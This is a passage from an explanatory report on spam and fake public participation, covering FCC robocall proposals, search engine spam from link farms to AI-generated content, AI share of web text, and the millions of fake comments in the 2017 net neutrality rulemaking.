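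Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls, however, fell from about five million in the 2021 financial year to just over 2.6 million in 2025, a drop of about 48%, although the 2025 total was higher than that for 2024. The agency credits the decline to its cases against internet telephone companies and suppliers of dialling software.

Carriers and phones now label or silence many suspicious calls, so the same number of robocalls may bother fewer people. Some people may also have stopped reporting them. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* notes that its figures come from unverified complaints rather than a survey, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

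Fraudsters also use text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover. Reported losses to imposter scams exceeded $3.5 billion in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service says the most common first contact was an automated text. The FCC declined to require authentication for texts because it thought the available methods needed more study.

### The FCC's proposals of 2026

In 2026 the FCC shifted its focus from callers to the carriers that serve them. *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports five major robocall proposals between late March and late July. One, from April, would require carriers to collect and verify more information about their customers. In *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, Liu and Quintin (2026) object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the proposal would make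 everyone who wants a phone number hand over personal details without stopping unwanted calls.

The May proposal avoids part of this objection by having carriers investigate one another. The United States has about 471 million telephone connections, but the database lists only about 11,000 carriers, so checking carriers is a much smaller job and involves fewer private citizens. Carriers would have to find out who owns a company before accepting its calls, monitor its traffic, and drop it if it was likely to be a source of illegal calls. The FCC also wants to write the A, B and C grades into its own rules and specify what a carrier must do before it gives an A.

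Two later steps follow the same approach. In September the agency proposed a scorecard rating how well carriers deal with illegal calls (Keith 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from obtaining US numbers directly (Phillips 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

The proposal on the database came in July, and NoticeWatch's *Open comment periods* lists 9 November as the end of the comment period. Forty-nine attorneys general sent suggestions, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) would let staff hold back a suspicious filing before it appears in the database. Staff might look for an address, owner or telephone number that matches that of a carrier they have already removed,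 or for a plan that closely resembles one from an unrelated company.

The search for similar plans may not work for long, because a fraudster with a chatbot can produce a different, plausible plan for each new shell company. The FCC also asks whether carriers should have to provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the carrier does not. A bank would probably investigate the company before issuing one, and the government could collect unpaid fines from the bank. A carrier that had lost its place would also need a new letter to return under another name.

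That would also burden small, honest carriers, which might have to pay a bank every year to stay in business. The FCC has asked whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years. The exemption would spare most established firms, but also any bad carrier that had lasted that long.

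## Search engine spam

Spammers who target a search engine don't have to contact anyone. They publish pages and wait for people to search for the subject. However many junk pages they publish, the pages do no harm unless they appear near the top of the results. There are only a few places there, so each junk page displaces a better one. A single junk page at the top of a popular search can mislead thousands of people. The owner of the displaced page isn't notified and sees only a drop in visitors.

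*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) dates web spam to the first search engines of the 1990s. Search engines rank pages partly by how often and where the words of a query appear on them, so spammers stuffed their pages with popular words, sometimes in white text on a white background so that only the search engine would read them. Google's spam policies still forbid both tricks.

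### How PageRank works

PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine, scores a page by the links it receives from other pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares it to a surfer who clicks on links at random. A page's score is the share of time the surfer would spend there. The calculation works like this:

1. Divide a total score of 1 equally among all pages.
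2. Let each page pass on 85% of its score, in equal parts, to the pages it links to.
3. Share the remaining 15% equally among all pages, as if the surfer sometimes got bored and jumped to a random page.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The random jumps give each page 0.05. C also receives half of what A passes on and everything that B passes on, so

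C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B).

The scores settle at 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as much because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A.

Now suppose a spammer owns B and builds a link farm, a group of pages that exist mainly to link to one another. The spammer adds three pages that link only to B and changes B to link only to them.

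| Page | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| B (the spammer's page) | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Three farm pages together | – | 0.44 |

B goes from last place to first, although nobody else has linked to it. Each new page gets a small score from the random jumps and passes most of it to B, and B no longer passes any of its score to C.

On the real web, three extra pages would make no visible difference. A spammer needed thousands of them, or links from pages that already had good scores. Blogs were an easy source of such links, because anyone could leave a comment containing one.

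### Nofollow and Penguin

On 18 January 2005, seven years after the PageRank paper, Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced that blogs could add a "nofollow" tag to links in their comments, and Google would give those links no credit. The search engines of MSN and Yahoo and the blog software company Six Apart backed the idea, according to *Can Comment Spam Be Stopped?* (Seltzer, 2005).

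The tag removed the reward for comment spam, but the spam continued. In *rel="nofollow"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2005) was optimistic but also passed on another blogger's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of finding an unprotected site. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that Google eventually closed the comments on its own blog for website owners, where most of them were off-topic or spam. Posting one more comment took so little effort that even a tiny chance of a useful link made it worthwhile. Nofollow protected Google's ranking, but bloggers still had to delete the comments. Seltzer had largely stopped the spam on one blog with a captcha, a puzzle that kept the spammers' software from posting.

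In April 2012 Google released an update called Penguin, which lowered the ranking of sites that broke its rules. Google (2012) would not reveal which signals the update used. Penguin changed about 3% of searches, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Launches “Penguin Update” Targeting Webspam In Search Results*. *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (Cutts, 2013) reported that a new version affected 2.3% of searches in American English. Google counts only changes that an ordinary user might notice, so replacing the tenth result might not count. Penguin went further than nofollow, which had made spam links worthless, because a site that manufactured links now risked losing its existing ranking.

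### Content farms

Content farms worked out what people were searching for, paid freelancers small sums to write an article on each topic, and made money from the advertisements beside it. They didn't need to cheat with links. The articles were original, readable and grammatical, so software that looked for copies or misspellings would not have flagged them. Before AI, these articles were the closest thing to spam that is both fluent and unique.

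The best-known content farm was Demand Media's eHow, whose output eWeek described as a mixture of solid and low-quality work. Search Influence's *Google “Farmer” Update* reports that Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, was satisfied with how little crude spam (the "V14gR4" kind) remained, but worried about what he called "shallow content". He traced his team's interest in the problem to 2009.

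Google responded about two years later with an update called Panda, which lowered the ranking of sites that copied from others, added little value or were not very useful. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced on 24 February that the update noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States, the only country it covered at that point. In August Google extended Panda to other languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of searches, according to the company's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

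Google kept most of Panda's signals secret too, and *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) told publishers not to dwell on them. Google did disclose that from April 2011 the ranking took some account of which sites users had blocked from their results (Google, 2011). Like the "report spam" button in email, this signal comes from readers' reactions and doesn't depend on how an article is worded. It also applies to a whole site, so blocks from readers who were tired of a farm's first few articles could count against the rest, even if the farm published a thousand different ones.

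Judging whole sites also hurt publishers who were not running content farms. Search Engine Land's *Lookback* says that Panda hit websites of all sizes across many industries, and 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* mentions smaller sites, some with many advertisements, that fell in the results. Other site owners complained that copies of their pages now ranked above the originals. According to *Google Panda*, Google publicly asked for examples to help it detect copies better. Google said its own evaluation data showed that results had improved, but it did not say how many sites it had demoted by mistake. Nobody else could count them, because search rankings have no equivalent of an email spam folder.

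Content farming continued after Panda. More than a decade later, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) classified the 45 sites that appeared most often in its Google searches for product reviews. Seven were review farms, which mass-produce low-effort lists and buyer's guides, and another four were outright spam.

### Judging purpose instead of authorship

In August 2022 Google introduced a "helpful content update" to reward sites written for people rather than for search engines. Search Engine Land's *Google algorithm updates* calls the update's overall impact relatively small. ChatGPT was released three months later, and sites could then produce articles without paying even a badly paid freelancer.

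Google rewrote its spam rules on 5 March 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT's release. Its earlier policy covered "automatically-generated content", but only if the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. The new policy covers "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it had become hard to tell whether software alone had produced a low-quality page. Google's current examples include using AI to make many pages that add nothing for users, combining passages from other sites, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are.

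Judging pages by their purpose and value spares Google from having to prove who or what wrote them. It also treats a company that uses AI to write a good manual more fairly than a ban on machine-written text would. But purpose and value are harder to measure than repetition. Google uses automated systems and, in some cases, human reviewers. When a reviewer penalizes a site, Google notifies the owner, who can ask it to reconsider. Google also employs people to rate pages for effort, originality and added value, but it uses their ratings only to test its ranking systems, and they don't directly change any page's rank.

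Google announced two other policies on the same day, both against exploiting another site's reputation. One bans buying an expired web address and using the old site's reputation to promote worthless pages, such as casino advertising on a former medical site. The other restricts pages that a respected site hosts for outsiders mainly to help those pages rank. Spammers who break into a company's email account also want to use a reputation that someone else built.

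### Whether search results improved

Bevendorff and colleagues ran the most detailed independent test of search quality, though it ended in September 2023, before the new policy. They ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, and collected the top 20 results about every two weeks for a year. They treated affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys, as a sign of commercial motive.

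| Where the pages came from | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| A simple research search engine, same searches | 18% |
| A large sample of the web | 2.35% |

The last row makes the search engines look worse than they are, because anyone searching for the best headphones is looking for the kind of page that carries affiliate links. A fairer comparison is with the research engine, which matches words and ignores links between pages. Google returned about 1.6 times as many pages with affiliate links as the research engine did. Plenty of honest reviewers use affiliate links, so having them doesn't make a page spam, but higher-ranked pages had more of them on average and more repetitive wording.

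Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update, and the August and September 2022 updates together removed several entirely. Affiliate pages then gradually returned until the next update. Over the whole year, Google's results improved somewhat on affiliate spam, but the vocabulary of the pages became less varied on all the search engines.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) followed a different set of searches through three of Google's broad ranking updates and two spam updates. On average, only about 36% of the pages Google returned for a search in October 2023 were still in the results in March 2024. Yet the updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites, though the average could hide changes in particular kinds of search. When a spammer's page visibly drops in the rankings, a better page hasn't necessarily taken its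 place.

### How much of the web AI now writes

Several teams have estimated how much text on the web comes from AI, mostly using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages, using pages from before 2022 to help correct for detectors' mistakes, much as the Columbia researchers did with spam emails. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, simply counted the pages that a detector flagged.

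Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, looked only at new articles. Its sample was 55,400 English-language pages (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked only for websites that consist mostly of machine-written text, judging each by 15 of its pages.

| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
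| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English websites archived January–July 2026 | 21% |

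Most of the differences come from what each team counted, since the web still holds many old pages. The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams used the same archive and the same free detector. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, corrected for AI text that the detectors missed, and weighted their sample to match the whole archive. These steps may not account for a threefold difference, so the true share is uncertain. Both teams found that the share is growing and is much lower on government and university sites.

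Detectors also work less well on newer models. He and Govindan's method missed about 2% of the sites they made in 2025 with Wix, a popular website builder. Wix then overhauled its AI tool, and in September 2026 the method missed all 67 new sites they made. It also missed every test site they created with five of the newest language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector correctly classified every page in a sample from the new Wix sites and old human-written sites. But using it to check 100,000 websites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free detector.

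### How much of it ranks

AI-generated text makes up a far smaller share of articles in Google's results than on the web as a whole. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of results for 31,493 searches in June 2025. Its detector classed 14% of the articles as AI-generated, and only 7% of those in first place. The true figures may be lower, because the detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles. Correcting for its known error rates gives roughly 10% overall and 3% in first place.

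Graphite contrasts this with AI's share of new articles, which is half, and suggests that this share has stopped growing because publishers found that AI-written articles rank poorly. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since search results also include articles from before ChatGPT. If detectors increasingly miss text from new models, that could also explain part of the levelling off. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages was rising faster after January 2025 than before, by about 8 percentage points a year.

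Bing seems to have done less to limit AI text in its results. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it, and 44% returned at least one mostly machine-written website in the top ten. Such sites made up 13.6% of the sites they could classify and had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others.

Nobody outside Google knows whether it ranks AI articles lower because of their quality, or because they are new and few people link to them. Links could explain much of the lower ranking, since spammers can use AI to write huge numbers of articles but can't easily get universities and newspapers to link to them. When Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, they found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked one.

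Some spammers therefore go back to older methods. He and Govindan found 32 machine-written websites that carried no advertisements but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links. These were in effect link farms, but better written than earlier ones. Their articles covered different subjects, but the researchers connected the sites because they all ran the same unusual code. Other spammers had taken over abandoned web addresses. The former site of a nonprofit research centre, for example, now hosted articles about weather and tattoos.

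Another 18 websites held more than 290,000 articles in total, and each site credited all of its articles to one invented author. The sites were exposed because they all collected their advertising money through a single account with AdSense, Google's advertising service. Google could presumably close such an account however varied the articles were, just as Visa could put pressure on the banks behind spam-advertised shops.

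Google also continues to update its spam detection. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, describes signs that its August 2026 update targeted mass-produced AI pages.

### Spam aimed at AI answers

Google now often answers a question with an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, that cites a few web pages. Spammers and marketers want their products to appear in it. A common tactic is to publish a list of the best products of some kind and put the company's own first. Such a list is hard to tell from an honest recommendation by its text alone, because it is fluent, may contain no false statement and doesn't need to be posted many times.

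On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam rules also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, PPC Land reports. The rules are hard to enforce. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on how difficult it is to stop the manipulation at its source.

There are early signs that the tactic is becoming less useful. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a search consultant's analysis, which found that citations of these self-promoting lists fell by 38% and that 83% of the AI answers that did use one left out the company that had published it. Google's John Mueller said in October that its systems would eventually catch up with such tricks (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

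That month Google also widened its advice to websites on spam posted by their users (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). The advice now covers tools that let people publish AI-generated pages or small apps under the tool's own web address. A spammer who uses such a tool benefits from the host's reputation, as comment spammers once did on blogs, and the host again has to remove the spam.

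## Fake comments in the 2017 net neutrality rulemaking

In 2017 the FCC received the largest known flood of fake public comments while deciding whether to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It had adopted the rules in 2015, under President Obama, to stop providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The rules relied on Title II of the Communications Act, which let the FCC regulate internet providers as common carriers, like telephone companies. Ajit Pai, the chairman under President Trump, proposed the repeal.

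The FCC took comments from 27 April to 30 August. In a Pew Research Center study, *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) counted 21.7 million online submissions. The FCC had received nearly four million when it considered the subject in 2014, then a record.

Many of the commenters were real. The FCC's website crashed after the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to write in. The agency's chief information officer blamed a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody deliberately swamps a site with traffic. According to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments*, the FCC's inspector general later concluded that the site had probably failed to keep up with the number of people commenting.

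The site did little to check who was writing. Hitlin and colleagues could confirm email verification for only 3% of the comments. The email address had no "@" in 9,190 comments, and nearly 17,000 gave the author's name as "Net Neutrality".

### Who sent the fakes

The New York attorney general's office began investigating around May 2017 and published its findings on 6 May 2021. It concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General*. The fake comments came from three sources.

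| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for the broadband industry | Over 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal | Made up |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal | Fake, many with foreign addresses |

Slightly more of the fake comments therefore supported net neutrality than opposed it. The student worked alone, using automated software. The industry's campaign was much more elaborate and attributed fake comments to real people.

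Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on that campaign. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* reports that the group hired six lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them, or sell actions taken in their names. Most of the comments were supposed to come from co-registration, in which people signing up for a marketing offer would see an invitation beside it to join the campaign against net neutrality. The offers ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products, according to Law&Crime.

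Nearly every lead generator made up people's answers instead of inviting them to comment. They copied names and addresses they already had and told their clients that these people had agreed to comment.

The campaign paid about 49 cents per comment, or 47 cents counting the half a million fake letters it sent to Congress, while the student probably spent almost nothing. Sending 8.5 million emails would have cost less than $700 at the prices spammers charged when the Storm botnet was active. The industry paid about 6,000 times the spammers' price because it was supposedly paying for the consent of real people, but a firm that copied an old list avoided nearly all the work of finding them.

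### How outsiders spotted the fakes

Reporters found the first fakes by contacting the people named on them. By 10 May, two weeks after comments opened, The Verge had asked several people whose names appeared on copies of the same message, and all of them denied writing it (Pressman, 2017, *FCC Buried By Fake and Hate-Filled Comments on Net Neutrality*).

Repeated text exposed the largest batch of fake comments. A study described in Techdirt's *98.5% Of Original Comments To The FCC Oppose Killing Net Neutrality* (2017) found 7.75 million comments with nearly identical wording and throwaway email addresses from the site FakeMailGenerator. Virtually all of them supported the existing rules. These were almost certainly the student's comments, since the number and position match.

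Repetition alone doesn't show that a comment is fake. Hitlin and colleagues at Pew found that only 6% of the comments were unique, and that the seven most common texts made up 38% of the total. But the most common text, with 2.8 million copies, was a form letter that real supporters could sign on a campaign website, battleforthenet.com. Such counts are also inexact. An FCC official told reporters that 7.5 million comments were copies of a single letter, far more than Pew found for any text. Estimates of the number of unique comments range from about 800,000, in Herz's *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, to the 1.3 million that Pew's percentage implies.

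Some senders tried to hide the repetition by swapping synonyms. In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal that looked different but came from one template. Software had filled each slot in the template from a list of interchangeable phrases. One comment said "individual citizens" where another said "people like me", and "services" became "products" (Fortune, 2017).

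A template with 13 slots and three phrases to choose from in each can produce 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, different texts. A program that looks for exact copies would treat every one as unique. Kao used software that groups texts by similarity, and the comments clustered together because they had the same ideas in the same order, with the same words between the slots. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warns that comments written by a language model would be harder to link, because they need not share a template.

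**Submission times.** Hitlin and colleagues found that the FCC logged more than 75,000 comments in a single second on nine occasions. People could not have submitted that many by hand, so software must have done it. One batch, on 24 May, contained 86,237 comments that were all slightly different but followed the same pattern. A batch on 18 May contained exactly the same number, so somebody may have uploaded the same file twice.

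Honest campaigns also submit comments in bulk, which weakens this evidence. The largest batch, of 475,482 comments on 19 July, consisted almost entirely of variations on the battleforthenet.com letter. A group that collects signatures for a week and then uploads them together will produce such a spike even if every signature is genuine. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) criticized Pew for lumping real activism together with fraud. The objection is fair as far as timing goes, because a spike shows that somebody used software but not whether the people named on the comments consented.

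Two organizations surveyed people whose names appeared on comments. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 supposed commenters, and 72% said they had not posted the comment. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, emailed a random sample of 450,000, quoted the comment filed under each person's address, and asked whether they had submitted it. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal said no, compared with 4% of the supposed opponents, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies* (2017).

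The gap between 88% and 4% exaggerates how much cleaner the comments against repeal were. A survey can reach people whose identities were stolen, but not the 7.7 million commenters the student invented, so it couldn't identify those comments as fake. People who were angry about finding their names on a comment may also have been more likely to reply.

### Tracing the names to a data breach

These methods showed that many comments were fake, but not who sent them. The FCC was little help. It gave the New York investigators "no substantive response" during their first six months, and it refused to give BuzzFeed News the server logs for comments that Kao identified.

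The FCC had let campaigns upload large files of comments through an account with the file-sharing service Box, and Jason Prechtel, a freelance journalist, had obtained records of who uploaded what. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, published in October 2019, describes how its reporters used these records to find that the 1.3 million comments Kao had identified were among 1.9 million uploaded by Media Bridge, a political consultancy.

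The reporters then ran large samples of email addresses through Have I Been Pwned, a website that shows whether an address has appeared in a known data breach. In Media Bridge's group, 94% of the addresses had appeared in the same breach, which exposed records that security researchers traced to a data management company in Texas. For every other major uploader, the figure was 50% or less.

Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a sign of valid data, since most Americans appear in some breach. That might explain matching email addresses, but the reporters also found names and street addresses copied exactly, including one address with underscores instead of spaces. One comment was filed under the name Luke Skywalker, of Marietta, Georgia, and the same details appeared in the stolen records.

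Nearly all of the remaining 6% seemed to come from an older FCC docket. In 2016, about 100,000 people had supposedly commented on a proposal about cable television boxes. A year later, 99.9% of those names and addresses reappeared in Media Bridge's upload on net neutrality. No honest campaign could persuade nearly everyone who signed one letter to sign another on a different subject.

The state's findings in 2021 matched this account. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, investigators found that an advertising firm had copied about 1.4 million people's details from the breach and about 100,000 more from the earlier docket. The firm had claimed that its online advertisements persuaded all these people to take part. BuzzFeed identified it as LCX Digital, which Media Bridge had hired to find commenters. Media Bridge denied any fraud and said it had submitted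 the comments openly under its own name.

Better writing would not have hidden this fraud, because the evidence came from names, addresses and upload records. But this method works only if the fake comments use real people's details, and here it didn't produce results until almost two years after the FCC voted.

### Small penalties, and none for the funders

Three lead generators settled with New York in May 2021 for a total of $4.4 million. Two more and an intermediary firm settled in May 2023 for $615,000, including payments to San Diego's district attorney and to Colorado. The table combines figures from Insurance Journal and Law&Crime.

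| Firm | Fake comments or responses on net neutrality | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence and React2Media | About 580,000 | $700,000 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient (intermediary) | Over 840,000, bought from other firms | $85,000 |

The penalties total just over $5 million, more than the whole campaign cost, so the firms as a group may have lost money on this job. But the penalties were very uneven. Lead ID paid two cents for each response it had invented. At the campaign's average price, 1.5 million comments cost about $740,000, though Lead ID would have received only part of that. The firms also had other clients, so they could still be profitable even if a penalty exceeded their income from one campaign.

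The broadband companies paid no penalties. The attorney general's office found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. The office still called the campaign's conduct troubling, because the organisers had ignored warning signs and concealed the industry's role.

Several layers of contractors separated the campaign's funders from the fraud. In the part of the campaign that BuzzFeed traced, Broadband for America hired the consultancy Century Strategies, which worked with Media Bridge, which hired LCX. Century Strategies said it had told its vendors to verify people's identities and had been assured that they did. Each client could say it had relied on the contractor below it.

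Fight for the Future, which campaigned for net neutrality, wanted the executives prosecuted. It is not clear that the public evidence would have supported criminal charges, but the outcome creates a bad incentive, because if clients are liable only for fraud they know about, they are safer not checking where their comments come from. The attorney general recommended stronger laws against impersonation and asked agencies to hold advocacy groups and their vendors responsible for what they submit.

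### Fakes in other campaigns

Besides net neutrality, the three firms that settled in 2021 had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, which produced over a million comments for federal agencies and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials. According to Insurance Journal, the attorney general's office found that lead generators had committed fraud in nearly all of the other campaigns it examined. In 2017 and 2018, LCX alone invented the responses behind some 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling. Those agencies' rules attracted far less attention than net neutrality, which may be why nobody noticed the fraud at the time.

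There had been earlier warnings. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, quotes FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel naming four other agencies that had found stolen identities and fake comments in their records: the Department of Labor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

State legislators had also received fake letters. In early 2017 Texas lawmakers got more than 17,000 letters supporting subsidies for private schooling and homeschooling. LCX, which had gathered the letters, said people had responded to its online advertisements. BuzzFeed examined the firm's data and found that Texans had apparently been as likely to sign at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. All 11 signers from one small town had supposedly used internet addresses belonging to a Major League Baseball company more than a thousand miles away.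 A district attorney investigated the letters and closed the case without publishing findings.

Campaigns forged letters from the public long before they used software to do it. Walker (2021), in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, describes a 2009 campaign against a climate bill in which a firm hired by a pro-coal group sent forged letters from supposed civil rights leaders, women's groups and veterans. Walker, a sociologist who studies the industry, expected the 2021 penalties to deter such campaigns only temporarily, if at all.

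### Whether the fakes changed the rule

The FCC repealed the rules on 14 December 2017 by three votes to two, with all three Republicans voting for repeal and both Democrats against. In a Good Authority article that month, the political scientist Steven Balla argued that the Republican majority, not the comments, was driving the result. The earlier rulemaking supports this view. Opponents of net neutrality claimed a "landslide" in the 2014 comments, but the commission, which then had a Democratic majority, adopted strong rules, also by three votes to two.

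FCC officials said that most of the comments had carried little weight. In a November 2017 call with reporters, a senior official said that form letters and statements of opinion had little bearing on the decision unless they offered new facts or serious legal arguments, according to *FCC net neutrality comments were largely ignored* (2017).

The flood could still have buried the comments that did contain facts and arguments. To test this, Handan-Nader (2022), in *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?*, used a search algorithm and a language model to compare the relevant information in nearly 24 million comments with what the FCC cited. Fake comments outnumbered the rest by three to one, yet the agency still cited much of the relevant information by relying on interest groups, as it always had.

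This is good evidence that the fakes did not stop the agency from finding expert arguments. A regulator that turns to organisations it already knows can cope with any number of junk comments, but it may overlook a useful comment from someone outside them. Randolph May, the veteran commenter who found it nearly impossible to search the docket for relevant data, had no such shortcut for reading other people's comments.

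Handan-Nader also concluded that the fakes may have distorted the impression the comments gave of how many people cared enough to act. The industry's campaign was meant to influence that impression. Its planners wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that they wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Pai already favoured repeal, so they only needed to keep the comments from looking like overwhelming public opposition.

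The campaign largely succeeded in obscuring what the public thought. Excluding comments from the 7.75 million throwaway addresses, 61% favoured repeal and 38% opposed it, according to the study that found those addresses. But that count excluded the student's fakes while still including millions of the industry's. Broadband for America publicised a figure of 69.9% in favour, after excluding comments that its own study considered "fake and unverifiable", according to Next TV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket*. Kao concluded in *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* that more than 99% of the comments people seemed to have written themselves favoured keeping the rules.

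Kao's figure is probably the best guide to the views of people who took the trouble to write, though they were not a representative sample of the public. But in 2017, both sides could cite a number as evidence of popular support. Nobody can know whether that made repeal easier, because we can't observe how Pai or Congress would have reacted to a docket without fake comments. The fakes probably didn't change the outcome, since the vote split along party lines. In October 2019 a federal appeals court largely upheld the repeal.

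Whether or not the fake comments affected the rule, they harmed the people whose names the firms had used. Sarah Reeves, who strongly supported net neutrality, found a comment opposing it under her own name and another under her mother's. Her mother had died more than a year before that comment was posted. The FCC offered no way to remove either comment.

Fake letters may also make it harder for real constituents to be heard. Gary Simrill, a South Carolina legislator, caught one in 2018 because it came in the name of a close friend and he phoned the friend. He told BuzzFeed that when an email arrives now, he wonders, "Is this fake advocacy or someone who really needs something?"

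## How US agencies changed their comment systems after 2017

In 2019, while New York was still investigating the net neutrality comments, a Senate investigations subcommittee and GAO both examined how federal agencies handled public comments. The law gave agencies little reason to check who was writing, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to identify themselves. Regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 agencies use, accepts anonymous comments. Since 2019, agencies have become better at handling copies of the same letter but have done much less to find out who sent them.

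### Growth in a few dockets

Agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. These figures come from *How Many Comments is a Lot?* by Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer public comments in federal jobs.

The early figures are rough. Regulations.gov opened in 2003 and agencies moved to it gradually, so part of the first increase probably reflects paper comments going online. The totals also leave out comments that agencies received but did not publish, and those sent to agencies with their own systems, including the 22 million net neutrality comments sent to the FCC.

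A small number of dockets attract enormous organised responses, and Marcum and Paine found that this is happening more often. The growth in comments did not come from agencies opening more dockets. Most proposed rules still get little attention. When GAO picked ten proposed tax regulations at random, five had drawn 11 comments or fewer, and one had drawn 11,050.

AI can explain only part of the increase. The first, sixfold rise ended years before ChatGPT's release, and nearly seven of the ten years in the latest period also came before it. Web forms and ready-made campaign letters were probably enough to cause the increase without AI.

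### Advice, tools and two bills

The Administrative Conference of the United States gave agencies the first general advice in Recommendation 2021-1, which is not binding. It appeared in the *Federal Register* on 8 July 2021, two months after New York published its findings.

In April 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, to consider guidance or tools for the same problems. Its administrator, Richard Revesz, reported on the work in November 2024. His report lists steps the office had taken and doesn't require agencies to do anything, though it is sometimes described as guidance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

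Congress has considered making some of this compulsory. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (H.R. 7528) did not become law before that Congress ended. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced a nearly identical successor, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643), in 2026.

| | Copies | Machine-written comments | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
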